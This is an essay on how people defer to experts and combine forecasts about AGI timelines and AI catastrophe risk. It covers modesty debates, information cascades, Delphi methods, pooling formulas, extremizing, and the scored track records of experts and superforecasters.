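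Shah accepted that this was a reasonable way to defer, but thought it did not settle Garfinkel's question, since someone still has to decide how many votes Yudkowsky gets. Cutting his share from 50% to 30% would redirect a fifth of the donor's resources. Shah also doubted that anyone could judge past advice well. He gave it 7 out of 10 as a guide to future usefulness but only 1 out of 10 for ease of evaluation, while he gave people's stated beliefs 3 for usefulness and 5 for ease. Ngo thought past advice was easier to judge than that. He argued that Yudkowsky's main effect was to get people working on alignment much earlier, which he and Shah both considered good. Shah replied that he had heard several machine learning researchers dismiss the subject as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky", and that others might have popularised it without him.

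Ngo and Shah never settled how much the votes matter. Ngo thought that doubling a worldview's share of the money would change little in AI alignment, because at the time nobody knew how to use more funding. He also thought that people choosing what to work on should mostly follow strong worldviews of their own. Shah answered that money wasn't the only resource, and that if a community sends 20% of its recruits towards Yudkowsky's research agenda instead of 10%, twice as many people will work on it. Shah seems right about this, particularly since newcomers have the least developed worldviews and so are most likely to need someone else's.

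Deferring to someone's worldview also takes more knowledge than deferring to their estimate. Owen Cotton-Barratt warns against deferring with too little "bandwidth", when the adviser can't learn enough about the situation or can't convey enough of the answer. In the extreme case, a person guesses from an article what someone would say, then defers to the guess. Newcomers come close to this if they read two of Yudkowsky's essays and try to work out what he would do with their savings.

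### The case for trusting oneself less

After Garfinkel replied to Ngo's first comment, Ngo ended a second one by declaring that "modesty epistemology" must be destroyed. He meant the view that people should form their beliefs mainly by looking at what other well-informed people believe. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis (2017) argues for an unusually strong version of this view, in which a person's own conviction should almost always count for no more than that of one other equally competent person.

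His main argument uses the example of Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges of trees. After they share all their evidence about one tree, Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. A bystander who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Adam knows that Beatrice is as reliable as he is, so he has no reason to favour his own answer either, and he should also say 60%.

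According to Lewis, Adam's 80% already takes account of his evidence about the leaves, so moving to 60% doesn't ignore it. If Adam then goes halfway back towards 80% because the leaves look so convincing, he ends up at 70%, which gives his judgement three times the weight of Beatrice's.

Lewis thinks laypeople should give their own opinion almost no weight when someone else knows far more, just as a person who can read an atomic clock gains nothing by averaging it with a sundial. Philosophers dispute whether a layperson should set their own reasons aside in favor of an authority's opinion or add that opinion to them. The answer seems to depend on whether the authority has already considered those reasons. If not, the layperson may have something to add, and Lewis suggests testing this by publishing the new argument and seeing whether experts change their minds.

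Lewis's rule gives little support to extreme confidence about AI risk in either direction. He advises people to believe what the relevant experts agree on, or to have little confidence in any answer if the experts disagree. Median estimates of the risk range from below 1% among superforecasters to 25% among leaders in AI safety, so someone following the rule would be very unsure. They would also give a famous pessimist's estimate the same weight as that of any equally competent person. If 19 such people say 10% and Yudkowsky says 99%, the average is about 14%.

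But the 19 should count as 19 opinions only if they reached 10% independently, since Lewis's case for averaging relies on people's mistakes cancelling out. If 18 of them copied their figure from the 19th, a modest person has only two independent opinions to average, which gives about 55%.

Deferring to others can also make a group's opinion less accurate even as it makes each member's more accurate. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* described an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each person's guess mixes what they see with the average of all the guesses so far. The more everyone defers, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight.

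Suppose the first person reports only what they see, and 99 others follow. If nobody defers, the crowd's average is as good as 100 independent observations. If everyone who follows gives the crowd half the weight, the average is as good as about 42 observations, and at 80% weight, about five. But with 80% deference, the hundredth person's typical error is about 40% of what it would be if they had guessed alone. Deferring makes their guess more accurate, but the crowd learns almost nothing from it. People can avoid this trade-off by acting on the combined estimate but publishing what they saw themselves.

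### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky has argued against modesty at length, though he does sometimes defer. He once spent about two months writing a script to help local rationality groups teach people to ignore sunk costs. His colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to find some volunteers and improvise a lesson instead. She still disagreed after hearing his reasons, but he went ahead because he trusted his own judgement about which of them was thinking more clearly. The script failed miserably, and since then he has hesitated to contradict her when she has heard him out.

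He says no general rule of modesty would have helped him. There were only two of them, so there was no majority to follow, and outsiders would have thought he had the better record as a teacher of rationality. He wants people to think mostly about the subject itself and to judge others' reliability by watching how often they turn out to be right.

Yudkowsky's best objection is that if people should average their beliefs with everyone else's, an atheist should accept the world population's average probability that God exists, perhaps 80%. When he put this to someone who held a modest view, they answered "Just no." Yudkowsky replied that anyone who rejects most of humanity's view this way is trusting their own judgement.

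Lewis's rule gives more weight to people who know more, so somebody has to decide who those people are. An atheist can defer to eminent scientists, who mostly don't believe in God, and a believer can defer to priests. Another EA Forum writer made a milder version of this point, saying that arguments should sometimes affect what people believe, if only by helping them choose whose opinions to count. On AI, someone who finds the argument for doom absurd will choose superforecasters as the experts, and someone who finds it obvious will choose safety researchers.

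Yudkowsky also denies that modesty protects anyone from crackpots. A crackpot can always claim to be an exception, as can someone who really is an exception. He argues that if nobody may rely on a reason that deluded people might also give, a real superintelligence should conclude that it is a psychiatric patient, because everyone who has so far believed themselves vastly more intelligent than a human was wrong. This argument succeeds against a rule that forbids people to use what they know about themselves, but it is weaker against Lewis, who lets people claim an advantage if they can explain what makes them better than the experts.

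None of this supports deferring to Yudkowsky. If people should earn trust by being right when their critics expected them to be wrong, a newcomer who has never seen him do this has little reason to defer to his 99% estimate. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him and has often warned them against deferring too much.

### When does a follower's agreement count?

In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a narrower version of this problem, asking what a layperson should make of an expert who has many supporters. He argued that supporters add no evidence if they would have agreed with the expert whether or not the expert was right, so a guru and a thousand disciples who believe whatever the guru says should count as one opinion.

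David Coady replied that even a blind follower has chosen whom to follow. If Bram is good at recognising experts, his following Ana is some evidence that she is one, even though he has never checked her claims. Jennifer Lackey argued that people who rely on someone else's word usually still use their own judgement. They may know whether the speaker is trustworthy, and would notice if the claim conflicted with other things they knew.

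By Bayes' theorem, someone's agreement with a forecast is evidence for it only if they would be less likely to agree with an unsound one. Suppose a visitor thinks Ana's forecast is 70% likely to be sound, and Bram, who has read her work, repeats it. If he would have repeated it whether or not it was sound, the visitor should stay at 70%. If he would repeat a sound forecast 95% of the time but an unsound one only 60% of the time, because he would often spot the flaw, his agreement multiplies the odds by 95/60, or about 1.6, and the visitor should move to 79%. If Chloe, Dev and Emil also repeat it after checking it equally well for different flaws, the figure rises to about 94%. If all four check only the arithmetic, and would catch or miss the same mistakes, it stays at 79%.

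Bram's agreement carries weight to the extent that he could have found a mistake and would have said so. Kokotajlo met both conditions when he reworked Cotra's spreadsheet and announced a much earlier date. If he had done the same work and kept her date, his agreement would have carried weight. Few outsiders could check METR's redacted report on Anthropic in the same way, so outsiders' agreement added little to what METR had said.

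Followers who find a mistake may also keep quiet about it, perhaps because they want a job with the person who made it. The visitor would then hear nearly as much agreement with an unsound forecast as with a sound one. Coady's argument has a similar limit. If Bram follows Ana because Chloe does, and Chloe follows Ana because Ana is already well known, their choices don't show that either of them can recognise an expert.

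### What is the estimate for?

The EA Forum user who thought of choosing an expert by rolling a die explained in the same March 2026 post why "defer to the experts" is incomplete advice, since people still have to choose which experts. Someone who chooses superforecasters gives weight to calibration, while someone who chooses the heads of AI companies gives weight to inside information. Working out a date without any help would mean learning machine learning from scratch and building a model of computing power, which nobody recommends.

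The user's reasons for studying the arguments before deferring included avoiding groupthink, being able to respond to new evidence, keeping surveys and prediction markets informative, and doing better work. These are good reasons to study AI, but most of them aren't reasons to expect that studying it will produce a more accurate date than Kokotajlo's or Cotra's.

How much someone should defer therefore depends on what they will use the estimate for. A researcher mostly needs reasons. Shah agreed with Ngo that for people whose job is to find new ideas, it matters more which arguments to take seriously than whether the risk is 10% or 50%. A researcher who thinks Yudkowsky's 99% is absurd may still learn a lot from his account of how an alignment method could fail, whereas the number alone would give them almost nothing to work with. Cotton-Barratt does recommend deferring when starting to learn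 an established subject, provided that the student stays intensely curious about why the teacher is right. He is less sure what to advise in fields that have no agreed way of measuring progress.

A donor needs probabilities, or at least a ranking of grants, and usually has no time to become an expert. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) advises people to respect how much work independent investigation takes and to say openly when they might be deferring. Donors can follow this advice more easily than most people because they can split their money. One who trusts two advisers equally can fund both plans without deciding who is right. The main danger is counting advisers as independent when they aren't. If a donor divides a budget between five grantmakers and four of them follow the fifth, the whole budget depends on one opinion.

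Somebody considering a new career has to choose between incompatible jobs, but they may not need a precise date for AGI to do so. Suppose that in 2026 Chloe can take a job in AI safety now or spend five years on a doctorate that would make her twice as useful afterwards. For simplicity, assume that only work done before AGI counts, and that every year of it is equally valuable. The doctorate is the better choice if AGI is more than ten years away. If one expert says 2040 and another says 2050, she can ignore the disagreement, because she should do the doctorate in both cases.

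If Ana's date of 2032 is right, the job is the better choice for Chloe. It gives her six years of useful work, while the doctorate leaves her only one year at double usefulness, which is worth two. If Emil's date of 2058 is right, the doctorate is better, with a total of 54 against 32 for the job. Chloe would have to be about 85% confident in Ana's date before the job was the better choice, so she could give Ana's date three times as much weight as Emil's and still choose the doctorate. The threshold would fall if early work on safety is worth more than later work, as many people in the field believe, and Chloe would have to look into that before deciding how far to trust Ana.

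## How can estimates be collected and combined without counting one source many times?

Chloe can decide how far to trust Ana's date only if she can tell Ana's opinion apart from other people's repetitions of it. This is much easier to do early, when a speaker can say in one sentence where a number came from. Someone who later averages fifty anonymous answers has no way to find the copies.

### Saying where a number came from

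Clarke's proposal takes the least effort. He asked people who have no time to form their own view of AI timelines to say whom they defer to and how, and he asked anyone who wants another person's estimate to ask how they arrived at it. He also wrote model answers. In one, the speaker has put their own numbers into Cotra's bio anchors framework after half an hour's thought and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know the report well enough to say whether they accept its assumptions. In another, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. In the last, the speaker has no independent view and doesn't know whom to defer to.

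A visitor who asked only for a year would have to count all three answers equally. With the full answers, the visitor can treat the first as a variation on Cotra's model and the second as Cotra's own estimate, and leave out the third.

Emrik tried to follow the advice in the comments. Matthew Barnett's argument that economies reward narrow, specialised services over all-purpose ones had moved Emrik's timelines later, while Yudkowsky and a few others had moved them earlier. Emrik added that this list of influences probably left some people out.

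Naming sources also keeps people from mistaking their own opinion for new evidence when others repeat it. Suppose Ana tells Bram her timeline estimate, Bram tells Chloe, and Chloe tells Ana, who takes it as fresh support. Judea Pearl's method for passing probabilities through a network, which came up in the 2019 LessWrong discussion of cascades, is guaranteed to be correct only if the network has no such loops. Networks of friends are full of them. One suggestion was to always cite sources, so that Ana would recognise her own estimate when Chloe repeated it.

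David Manheim showed how to report a mixed estimate. A forecaster might say that their own model gives 25%, but that they weight it equally with a consensus of 90%. The result is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 90%, or 57.5%. The listener then knows the forecaster's independent impression (25%), their all-things-considered view (57.5%) and how much weight they gave the consensus.

The 57.5% alone could badly mislead someone collecting estimates. Suppose the five colleagues' own models give 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 40%, and each colleague averages that figure with the 90% consensus. Their final estimates are 50%, 55%, 57.5%, 60% and 65%. Someone who hears only these will think that nobody considers the event unlikely, although all five models put it below 50%. The final estimates average 57.5%, compared with 25% for the models' figures.

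The case for disclosure is based on arithmetic like this rather than on experiments. Disclosure takes speakers little time but can be somewhat embarrassing, and Gaensbauer's unanswered questions suggest that many people won't volunteer the information.

### Asking before people have talked

A survey can rely less on candour if it asks everyone privately first. The Delphi method, from the 1950s, starts this way. As *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) describes it, everyone writes down an estimate and their reasons. A moderator shares these anonymously with the whole group, people revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the group agrees. The moderator usually combines the answers with a mean or median.

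At the research institute, Bram would have to write down his estimate of 2045 before hearing Ana's estimate of 2032. Chloe would then read both arguments without knowing which came from the colleague everyone admires. If Bram later changed his mind, the moderator would still have his first answer, which would have stayed hidden in a cascade.

The Delphi method has a fairly good record. In Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Delphi groups did better than a statistical combination of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so much of the benefit may come from having some structure at all. Researchers have also often tested simplified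 versions in the laboratory, so it is hard to know which parts of the method matter.

Separate evidence supports hiding names and votes. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a 1955 experiment in which people conformed significantly less when they exchanged opinions anonymously than when they could see one another. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) mentions a study of an artificial music market, where almost any song of average quality could become a hit once listeners saw how often others had downloaded it. Votes on a forum post are a signal similar to download counts. A forum could hide the votes and the author's name until a reader has entered an estimate.

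*Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, a comparison of Delphi with prediction markets, calls Delphi relatively simple and cheap. It still needs a moderator and takes everyone's time over several rounds. Because responses are anonymous, readers can't give extra weight to an engineer who works with the newest AI systems every day. In a small field, they may also recognise who wrote an argument despite the anonymity.

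For AI timelines, the bigger difficulty is that Bram may have heard Ana's date at a party two years before the survey, and a moderator can only keep it from him on the day. The private first round would work better on questions that don't have a famous estimate yet, such as how much a particular AI company will earn next year.

### Does hearing other people's estimates make a group less accurate?

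Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, including how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. On two questions they learned nothing about one another's answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's answers.

The students who saw other people's answers gave more similar answers themselves, but their groups did not become significantly more accurate. The students also became more confident, even though the true value tended to end up further from the middle of their group's answers and closer to the edge.

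Convergence can help each person while doing nothing for the group. The reason is an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

(error of the average)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the estimates.

Suppose AGI arrives in 2054. The colleagues' independent impressions run from 2032 to 2058 and average 2045, which is nine years too early. In squared years, the identity is 81 = 158.6 − 77.6. If each colleague moves halfway to the average, it becomes 81 = 100.4 − 19.4. Their typical error has fallen from 12.6 years to 10, so each may correctly feel that listening to the others was sensible on the whole. But the average is still nine years too early, and the latest of the five dates is now in the middle of 2051, so a planner who prepares only for years within their range will be unprepared for 2054.

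Something like this happened in Zurich. According to Becker, a reanalysis of the data found that individual students had become more accurate.

Gürçay and colleagues found clearer benefits when people could talk. Students in Pennsylvania answered 16 questions alone, discussed each one by online chat for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and answered again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on three quarters of the questions. Students who answered twice without discussion didn't improve on any question. The chat let people share their reasons, which the students in Zurich couldn't do.

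Reasons can't be the whole explanation, though, because people in another experiment improved by seeing only numbers. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested how the pattern of connections affects a group's guesses. They placed 1,040 people in online networks of 40 and asked them, for example, to guess the number of candies in a jar. After each of the first two rounds, people saw the average of their connections' guesses. In half the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

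In the equal networks, the average person's error fell by 23% and the error of the group's average by 10%, even though the guesses became much less varied. People whose first guesses were better changed them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. In the networks with a central person, the error of the group's average fell by 43% when that person's first guess pulled the group towards the truth, but the group got worse when it pulled the other way.

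AI-risk communities probably look more like the networks with a central person, given how often people in the 2022 survey named the same few sources. The equal networks also relied on better-informed people sticking to their estimates. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes to use this kind of difference by identifying the people who resist influence. Someone who is good at guessing quantities may well know it from experience, but nobody has that experience with AGI, so a person who won't change an estimate of 2032 may be well informed or merely stubborn.

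A central, influential person can sometimes make a group more accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. When a few people's first guesses were extremely high, groups with unequal influence tended to do better, because those guesses could greatly raise the average in a group with equal influence. Equal influence was better when the first guesses didn't include such extremes. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) describes a mathematical model in which a group's initial diversity and accuracy likewise determine whether influence helps.

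Forecasts of AGI's arrival have a long tail, since some people say 2100 or later. In the model that Almaatouq and his co-authors used, everyone was equally likely to be the influential person, so that person was rarely a wild guesser. But communities choose their leading figures, sometimes because those figures' views are striking. A median gives the same protection against wild guesses without a leader.

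### Does a public forecast create a new anchor?

One of the two LessWrong members who offered prizes for work on cascades in 2019 paid his share through Metaculus AI, a new platform for forecasting AI. He wrote that the platform was meant partly to help the AI safety and policy communities avoid information cascades. A platform can do this by recording many people's probabilities and giving newcomers a pooled forecast, so they don't have to pick a famous person to believe.

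Forecasters can also copy the pooled forecast itself. Suppose the first forecaster on a new platform enters 2032, and everyone who follows would enter 2045 if they couldn't see the average. If each of them instead enters the date halfway between 2045 and the displayed average, the average will be about 2040 after ten forecasters and the middle of 2043 after a hundred. With the average hidden, it would be the end of 2044 after a hundred, so displaying it gives the first date about 11 times the influence it should have.

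The platform could avoid this by showing the average only to people who have already entered a date, and by keeping their first answers. Showing all the answers instead of the average probably isn't enough. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that the two methods improved accuracy by similar amounts. In the Zurich experiment, both left the true value further from the centre of the students' answers, though the effect was larger when students saw only the average.

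Most people visit a forecasting site to see the forecast, so hiding it makes the site less useful to them. Competition can also distort the forecasts people enter. Manheim pointed out that if the crowd's forecast is 90% and exactly right, a contestant who enters 95% will beat it nine times out of ten. If enough contestants do this, the visible forecast will drift upwards without any new evidence.

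### Mean, median or odds?

The mean is the most familiar way to combine estimates, but a few extreme answers can distort it. In the Zurich experiment, the true number of murders was 198. The mean of the students' first guesses was 838 because a few were far too high, while the median was 170. The geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root, was 174.

A single extreme AGI date can distort the mean in the same way. If Emil changes his date from 2058 to 2300, the mean of the five colleagues' dates rises from 2045 to 2093, while the median stays at 2045. The geometric mean of the waiting times from 2026 gives a date of 2042 before the change and 2051 after.

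Forecasters can combine probabilities by converting each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), taking the geometric mean of the odds, and converting the result back to a probability. Lowering one estimate from 1% to 0.1% then changes the result about as much as lowering it from 10% to 1% would, whereas it barely changes an ordinary mean. This is often an advantage, because a person who says 1% and a person who says 0.1% disagree a lot about the danger.

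Carelessly stated extreme figures are a problem. Suppose four people put p(doom) at 1%, 5%, 10% and 30%, and listeners report the estimate of a fifth, a pessimist, as either 90% or 99.99%.

| Formula | If the pessimist says 90% | If the pessimist says 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 29% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16% | 43% |

With the geometric mean of odds, the pooled estimate nearly triples because of a difference the pessimist may never have thought about. A single answer of 0% or 100% would override all the others. The median avoids this, but it would give the same 10% if the pessimist said 11%. Anyone pooling p(doom) estimates should therefore calculate all three and find out why they differ before publishing any.

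### Counting sources instead of people

None of these formulas corrects for copying. Suppose ten people each give a p(doom). Eight say 40% because they all trust the same source, and the other two, working independently, say 5% and 10%.

| Formula | Each person counts once | Each source counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33.5% | 18% |
| Median | 40% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 30% | 14% |

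Grouping the answers by source changes the result much more than switching formulas does. Although the median was the least affected by extreme answers, it is the most affected by copied ones. If more than half the group repeats one number, the median is that number regardless of the other answers.

Counting the eight as one may give them too little weight if some of them checked the source's reasoning. A compromise is to give the eight together a weight equal to their effective number of independent estimates. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, that number is about 1.8, and the weighted mean is 23%.

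The main drawback of grouping is that someone has to decide who belongs together, as analysts did with the 2022 survey. An analyst who disliked high estimates could group all the pessimists together and leave the optimists separate. Analysts would find it harder to skew the result, even unconsciously, if they published their grouping rule before seeing anyone's estimates. Grouping also gives every source equal weight, even though the one that eight people chose may be the best of the three.

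Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to examine the theories of progress behind AGI forecasts rather than average the forecasts as separate data points. Their "scaling maximalists" think that larger versions of today's systems, with some help from AI itself, could reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another camp thinks that AGI needs new ideas, which could take until the 2050s or later. A third expects slow economic change however soon the technology arrives. Under this approach, a hundred forecasts that repeat the scaling argument count as one argument. Decision-makers still have to judge how likely each theory is by some means other than counting its supporters.

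### When should agreement make the answer more extreme?

Suppose Ana, Bram and Chloe each say there is a 70% chance of AGI before 2040. If they all read the same report, their combined estimate should still be 70%. But if they all started at 50% and then found separate evidence, each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together, the three pieces of evidence multiply the odds by (7/3)³, or about 12.7, so the combined estimate should be about 93%.

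Extremizing means pushing a combined probability further from 50% to allow for the separate evidence behind the estimates. The more that evidence overlaps, the smaller the push should be. If its correlation is 0.5, three estimates of 70% count as 1.5 independent ones, so the combined odds are (7/3)^1.5, which is a probability of about 78%.

It also depends on where people started, which is a serious problem for p(doom). Suppose three people with separate evidence all say 10%.

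| Where all three started | What their evidence implies together |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 93% |

People who now say 10% have each found strong evidence of safety if they started at 50%, but strong evidence of danger if they started at 1%. Ordinary extremizing assumes a starting point near 50%, so it would lower the 10%. Nobody knows what starting point most people had in mind for AI catastrophe, or whether they had one, so extremizing a p(doom) could easily move it in the wrong direction.

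Extremizing did seem to improve the combined forecasts in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, though it is hard to tell how much it really helped. If 90% is exactly right, changing it to 95% looks like an improvement on nine questions out of ten, and the loss shows up only on the tenth. Manheim thought that each season of the tournament had too few questions to reveal this. An AI Impacts overview of the tournament mentioned more recent data suggesting that the success was a fluke. When a LessWrong reader asked about the data, the overview's author said that a researcher had mentioned it in conversation.

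The case for extremizing estimates from AI-risk communities is weaker because their members share so much of their evidence. When they agree on 70%, a combined estimate close to 70% is usually safer than a more extreme one.

### What if people don't know where their number came from?

Most of these methods work best with information that few people can supply. Even Lifland, who has documented his estimates unusually well, can't fully explain why he changed some of them.

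If the eight people at 40% can't name a source, an analyst can still show how much the missing information matters by reporting two means. The mean is 33.5% if all eight reached their estimate separately and 18% if they all got it from one person. Publishing both is more honest than choosing one, though it may annoy readers who want a single number.

Aaron Mai, commenting on Clarke's post, suggested an experiment that wouldn't depend on anyone's memory. He would ask effective altruists how likely they think some claim is, show them a probability given by an expert, a professor in another field or a layperson, and ask again. If the participants had no earlier evidence about the claim, comparing their new answers with the odds rule would show whether they moved too far or not far enough. The experiment would show how people defer to a number they have just seen. It couldn't trace where the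 2032 that Emil picked up over lunch came from, because that would require Emil to have written down who said it.

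## Can track records and calibration show whose estimates to trust?

Even if nobody can trace an estimate to its source, a listener can check how well the person giving it has predicted other things. A long record of accurate forecasts would be a good reason to defer to someone, but records relevant to AGI or doom are hard to find.

### How to score a forecaster

Checking a forecaster's calibration means taking all the events they called 70% likely, counting how many happened, and doing the same for their other probabilities. This takes a lot of predictions, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten unrelated predictions at 70% has a 15% chance of getting five or fewer right.

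If half of all questions turn out yes, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely. The Brier score penalises this as well as poor calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

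One survey about AI progress in 2025, for example, asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts of the 421 respondents.

| Would OpenAI raise its risk rating? | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 |
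| Chemical, biological and nuclear threats, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time. But three questions about one company's ratings are far too few to show that the group had no skill.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe, whereas a contest that rewards only the winner can encourage them to exaggerate. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%.

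Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Across seven questions they gave 906 usable ranges, and about 77% of these contained the true value. This suggests excellent calibration, but the evidence is limited because the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes. If everyone had copied one person's ranges, either all or none of the ranges for each question would have contained the true value.

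### Why nobody can score a p(doom)

If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. As long as people survive, scores favour the optimists, but only slightly. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, her Brier score will be 0.000025, compared with zero for someone who called it impossible. Even if she gave the same 0.5% to each of ten years and all ten passed safely, the odds that she was right, rather than someone who saw no danger, would fall by only 5%. Many pessimists also expect the danger to come only once AI is far more capable, so safe years before then hardly count against them.

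Timelines can be scored eventually, but slowly and unevenly. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2033, someone whose median was 2032 will look a little worse, even though they put half their probability on later dates. Someone whose median was 2058 can look bad before that year only if AGI comes early. Some forecasts may never be scored. The AI Futures Project's dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments slow it down, nobody will be able to show that those dates were wrong.

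In a study cited by Sarma and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 past predictions about AI timelines. They found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from old predictions that had already failed.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and short-term outcomes that can stand in for long-term ones are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock now help run the Forecasting Research Institute, which held its existential risk tournament later in 2022.

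### Which forecasters were too cautious?

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On the AI questions, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened, but the superforecasters had given much lower ones.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
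|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio measures how strongly one result favours the experts. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this is double counting again, this time of questions rather than people. All four results came from language models improving faster than expected, so someone who didn't foresee that would get all four questions wrong. If the four results amount to one surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

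The experts' advantage disappeared in other fields. The median climate expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect faster progress in their own field than outsiders do, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in green technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

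Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, which suit such rules. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule that extended current trends either.

Two earlier contests give reason to doubt that AI experts beat superforecasters on AI. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran both, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes them. Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in the first contest and did so again for progress in the 2023 follow-up, but AI experts underestimated it even more.

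Experts on the institute's regular panel have since made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts' 14% would have been about two. The experts were still too cautious, since AI had already reached the score they predicted for 2030.

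In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) acknowledges that METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos before the three-week survey closed. That was more than four fifths of the increase the experts expected by December. The superforecasters, previously the more cautious group, expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

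### Did people with short timelines predict better?

These misses favour people who expected faster progress, and such people did fairly well in the 2025 survey. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
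|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

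They were close on most benchmarks, but even they expected only about half the actual revenue. They also greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

Within the survey, however, people with shorter timelines did no better. On the five benchmarks most relevant to AI research, those who expected the all-task milestone after 2030 scored slightly higher than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI explains that a person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks show little about real work. Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree on roughly this point. The survey included few real sceptics, though, because 90% of respondents expected the milestone by 2040.

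Some bold predictions for 2025 failed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a public record of dated claims, marks Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human as mostly false. Another entry is a forecast with a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that year. None did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.36. A listener who trusted whoever expected the fastest progress would have done badly on both questions.

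### How close was AI 2027?

Kokotajlo became influential partly because of a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which predicted five years of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he got nearly all of it right. It lists a few errors, two of them events that happened years earlier than he predicted. The claim comes from a co-author of *AI 2027*, who is not a neutral judge.

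People also noticed the 2021 post because its predictions turned out well. If 200 people had written such scenarios and each had a 2% chance of looking this prescient by luck, about four would have, and readers would remember only those four. A fairer test is how accurate a forecaster's predictions are after people have started listening.

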